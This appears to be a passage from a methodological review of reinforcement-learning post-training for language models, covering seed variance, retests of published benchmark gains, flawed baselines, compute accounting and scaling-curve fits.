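In the handbook *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Verma (2026) applies the usual sample-size formula to training language models by reinforcement learning. With a standard deviation of 5 points between runs, a researcher needs about 16 runs per method to establish a gain of 5 points, 44 for 3 points and 99 for 2 points. Verma describes a 5-point gain with three runs as defensible in one caption, but as only suggestive in the accompanying table. Three runs would detect such a gain about 16% of the time.

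Other groups have measured much less variation. In *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026), the average over six maths tests had a standard deviation of only 0.4 to 0.6 points across three runs. With a standard deviation of 0.5, three runs per method are enough to reliably detect a difference of about 1.6 points, so detecting a 2-point gain would not take 99 runs.

Part of this contrast may come from how researchers measure the score. *The Illusion of Diversity* used 32 answers per question. If experimenters score each run with one answer per AIME question, the scores will scatter by about 5 points even if training is perfectly repeatable. Sampling more answers usually takes much less compute than training more models, so it makes sense to do that first. Verma recommends reducing the variance as well as adding runs. One configuration in the handbook had a third of another's standard deviation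 and needed six or seven runs instead of 56.

Some training methods vary more than others. DPO learns from stored pairs of better and worse answers instead of generating new ones. In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Li (2026) ran DPO five times on a model with 1.5 billion weights and found a standard deviation of 2.3 points on GSM8K, a test of school maths. Li had also found that a software fault kept the seed from reaching part of the training program, which made supposedly independent runs identical. A reader could have mistaken their standard deviation of zero for exceptional stability.

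A single seed can also give the wrong sign for a small effect. *When Correct Solutions Repeat* (2026) compares a new method with GRPO on AIME questions using three seeds. On single attempts, the new method was 0.1 points behind with one seed, 1.0 ahead with another and 0.5 behind with the third. The main experiment used the seed with the 1-point gain. The evidence for an advantage is much stronger when the model has 256 attempts per question and needs only one correct answer, because the new method then led with all three seeds, by 2.3 to 4.4 points.

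### Published gains measured again

Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) retested models that other researchers had released. They used the same software and type of GPU for every model, chose suitable sampling settings for each, and repeated the short tests ten times. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports a separate comparison with 32 answers per question. The table shows AIME 2024 scores for R1-Distill-1.5B and three models made by training it further with reinforcement learning.

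| Model | Published score | Retest by Hochlehnert and colleagues | Retest by Tu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-1.5B, the starting model | | 28.7 | |
| Open-RS3 | 46.7 | 29.7 | 30.9 |
| STILL-3 | 39.3 | 34.7 | 31.5 |
| DeepScaleR | 43.1 | 37.0 | 38.5 |

Almost all of Open-RS3's apparent advantage disappeared. Its published score is 17 points above the first retest, or 3.7 times the standard deviation between repeated tests. A single lucky test is unlikely to explain this gap unless someone picked it from many. DeepScaleR kept a gain of about 8 points, both on this test and on AIME 2025, and Hochlehnert and colleagues considered it the only model in this group with robust improvements. They found no significant gain for STILL-3, but a test with 30 questions can't rule out a real gain of a few points.

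Reinforcement learning had clearer effects on models that had not already been trained on worked examples of reasoning. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, Oat-Zero raised the score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 64.3% to 79.4%. The gain was 7.3 points on AIME 2024 but only 0.1 on AIME 2025, which suggests that Oat-Zero's training or development fitted the older test too closely.

Some models scored higher when retested than their papers had reported. Tu and colleagues measured one 32-billion-weight model at 1.6 points above its published AIME score. Another model scored 8.7 points lower than published on one maths test but 6.4 points higher on a different one. Some of the original papers averaged answers by different rules, so these gaps do not reflect error alone.

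*Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims* (Chandak, Goel and Prabhu, 2025) examined seven widely shared papers. Most of them reported a score for the starting model that was well below its official or standardised result, and in several, the trained model did worse than the properly measured starting model. One of the seven, *Spurious Rewards*, reported that Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on MATH-500 even when the rewards were random. It reported a starting score of about 49%, but Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 64.3%. Measured from 64.3%, the gain would be only about 6 points.

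That subtraction combines scores measured in two different ways, and a better test might also raise the trained model's score. Chandak and colleagues compared published figures and did not retest both models. Their comparison therefore shows that the evidence for the gains was inadequate, but not how large the gains were.

### A wrong prompt works like an untuned baseline

The apparent gain from training has two parts:

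reported gain = (trained model − starting model measured well) + (starting model measured well − starting model as measured).

The second part corresponds to what an ordinary baseline would gain from tuning. It arises even when both models get the same prompt, because training adapts only one of them to it. The reward is zero if the checker can't find the final answer, so the model learns during training to put the answer where the checker can find it. The starting model hasn't learned this, so it may solve the problem and still get no credit.

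The way a model is tested can change its score a lot. In Li's tests, a starting model with 3 billion weights scored 10.7% on GSM8K under a strict rule for finding the answer and 62.9% under a flexible one. *Demystifying Design Choices of Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (Xie, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports that training Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct with a very simple method raised its GSM8K score from 0% to 45%. Li measured the same model at 19.6% before training, using a different prompt and less random sampling. Much of the 45-point rise may therefore come from learning the test format. Learning the format is useful if the model will run in that format, but the rise is weak evidence of better mathematical reasoning.

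Sampling settings have a similar effect. The *temperature* controls how random the choice of each token is, and Hochlehnert and colleagues saw accuracy change by up to 15 points when they varied it. Setting the limit on answer length too low also penalises models that write long solutions, because it cuts them off before the final answer. Verma describes a trained model that beat its starting model by 16.7 points when both always chose the most probable token, but lost to it by 23.6 points when both first generated a long chain of reasoning.

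#### A bug in the baseline's training

Baselines other than the starting model can also be too weak. In *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*, Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026) checked a series of papers on methods that mix imitation of worked solutions with reinforcement learning. The papers reported that these methods worked better than the standard order of imitation first and reinforcement learning second.

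DeepSpeed, a widely used training library, had a bug that affected the imitation stage in one memory-saving mode. The library divided each batch into portions but passed only the first portion's gradients to the optimiser. A second bug, in another program, gave each portion equal weight regardless of how many tokens it contained. The first bug weakened only the baselines, because the new methods ran in different software that didn't have it.

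With both bugs, imitation alone averaged 48.3% over six tests. Fixing them raised the average to 54.0%. Each version had three runs, with standard deviations below 1 point. After reinforcement learning, the corrected baseline averaged 57.0% on a slightly different set of six maths tests, compared with a published 53.2% for the best mixed method.

Another paper's baseline had poor settings instead. Its learning rate for imitation was a tenth of the usual value, and better settings reduced the new method's lead over imitation alone from 7.6 points to 2.1.

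On three tests outside mathematics, the best mixed method still beat the corrected baseline, by 62.5% to 59.9%. Limozin and colleagues retrained only two of the mixed methods, once each, and one of these scored almost 4 points below its published average. The new runs may therefore understate how well the mixed methods perform, although the main comparison uses the higher published scores.

### Steps, tokens and GPU-hours

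Environment steps are a less useful measure of computing time for language models, because most of the time goes into generating answers and updating the model, and almost none into running the environment.

| Unit | What can differ at the same count |
|---|---|
| Training steps | Answers per step, their length, answers generated but discarded |
| Generated tokens | Size of the model, cost of updates |
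| GPU-hours | Type of GPU, quality of the software, idle time |
| Elapsed time | Number of GPUs |

A plot of results against training steps doesn't show how much compute each step takes. In Khatri and colleagues' standard configuration, one step uses 48 prompts with 16 answers each. With answers of up to 14,336 tokens, a step can generate 11 million tokens. A method that shortens answers reduces the compute per step, while one that discards prompts on which all answers agree and generates replacements increases it.

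Xie and colleagues increased the number of answers per prompt from one to 64 and gained between 4 and 17 points, depending on the model and dataset. Each training round required 64 times as many answers. A fair comparison would show what the simpler method could achieve with that much computation.

#### When generation doesn't wait

In synchronous training, the model generates a full batch of answers before it updates, so GPUs that finish early wait for the longest answers. Asynchronous training avoids much of this waiting by letting some GPUs generate while others update the model. But many answers then come from an older version of the model, so the training becomes partly off-policy.

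Li, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?*, found that models learned more slowly per training step when the answers they trained on could come from older versions of the model, especially when the lag could reach eight updates. Their method, which discards some of the outdated answers, matched the accuracy of synchronous training with 47.1% less GPU time. A comparison at equal steps would have hidden most of this advantage, just as it hid PPO's speed in parallel robot simulation.

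Part of their comparison uses the best of several checkpoints, chosen by its results on the same six tests used for the final score. This can favour a method whose scores fluctuate. *DyJR* (2026) acknowledges the same risk but reports that the last checkpoint was the best in every run, so the selection did not affect its results.

Asynchronous training also needs its own settings. *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO* (2026) varied how many updates pass before the generating GPUs receive the new weights. Quadrupling this interval reduced the highest stable learning rate to about a quarter of its value. An experimenter who reuses the synchronous learning rate may therefore see a collapse that better tuning would prevent. However, a lower rate can merely postpone the collapse until after a short experiment ends.

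### What can replace a hundred runs?

Authors can reasonably reply that they don't have enough compute for the number of runs the formula requires. Testing two methods with 99 runs each, at 16,000 GPU-hours per run, would take about 3.2 million GPU-hours, eight times the computation in Khatri and colleagues' whole study. Several approaches that need less compute can help, but each addresses only part of the uncertainty.

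When a model answers each question once, increasing the test from 30 questions to 500 lowers the largest possible standard error from 9.1 to 2.2 percentage points. Comparing two models question by question makes the comparison more precise, because both models usually do worse on hard questions. Wang gives an example using HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, and assumes a model that solves half of them. An unpaired comparison needs a difference of about 11 points to reach significance. Pairing reduces this to 8 points, and pairing with many answers per question reduces it to 2 to 4 points.

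These measures show which of two trained models is better, but one model may have had a lucky training run. When results vary little between training runs, three runs can be enough. In *Visual Evidence Prototype-Guided Policy Optimization for Visual Reasoning* (2026), the new method beat its baseline by 3.2, 3.7 and 2.5 points in average score across 14 tests, while runs of the same method varied by only about 0.3 points. The 95% interval for the gain was 1.6 to 4.7 points, assuming normally distributed differences.

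**Small-scale replication.** Smaller models make it practical to do many runs, and Li completed about 240 in 235 GPU-hours. But the ranking of methods can change with model size. SimPO, a variant of DPO, came last among five methods on GSM8K at 1.5 billion weights, with 38.7%, but first at 7 billion, with 85.8%. Li trained the larger models by adjusting only a small set of added weights, which takes less compute, although this made little difference in a check at 3 billion. Li also used the same learning rate throughout, so some of the reversal may have occurred because that rate suited different methods at different sizes.

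Li also compared 19 variants of DPO with the original, using five runs each, and none was significantly better after correction for multiple tests. The best variant gained 4.1 points. With standard deviations of around 2 points, five runs could easily miss smaller improvements, so the experiment doesn't show that all the variants perform equally well.

**Fitted curves.** Khatri and colleagues use many measurements from each run to estimate how accuracy grows with compute:

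R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀)/(1 + (C_mid/C)^B).

Here C is the number of GPU-hours, R₀ the starting accuracy, A the ceiling, C_mid the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and B the steepness of the curve. Two hypothetical methods show why the curve can be more informative than a single score. Both start at 30% and have B = 1.5. The first has a ceiling of 50% and reaches half its gain after 1,000 GPU-hours. The second has a ceiling of 60% but needs 3,000 GPU-hours to reach half its gain.

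| GPU-hours | First method | Second method |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 40.0% | 34.8% |
| 4,000 | 47.8% | 48.2% |
| 16,000 | 49.7% | 57.7% |

Khatri and colleagues found such reversals. Smaller batches, for example, sometimes looked better early but fell behind with more compute. Curves fitted to the first 8,000 GPU-hours of stable runs gave good predictions of their performance at 16,000. The researchers measured performance on 1,000 problems kept out of training, with 16 answers to each, so their measurements were much less noisy than an AIME score.

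A curve with many points still comes from a single run, so Khatri and colleagues trained their final method three times. The estimated ceiling varied by about 2 percentage points. Using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%, which is well outside that margin, but a 1-point difference between ceilings falls within it. The margin comes from only three runs of one stable method. Some of the configurations they tried became unstable after about 4,000 GPU-hours, which a smooth curve fitted to earlier measurements would not have predicted.
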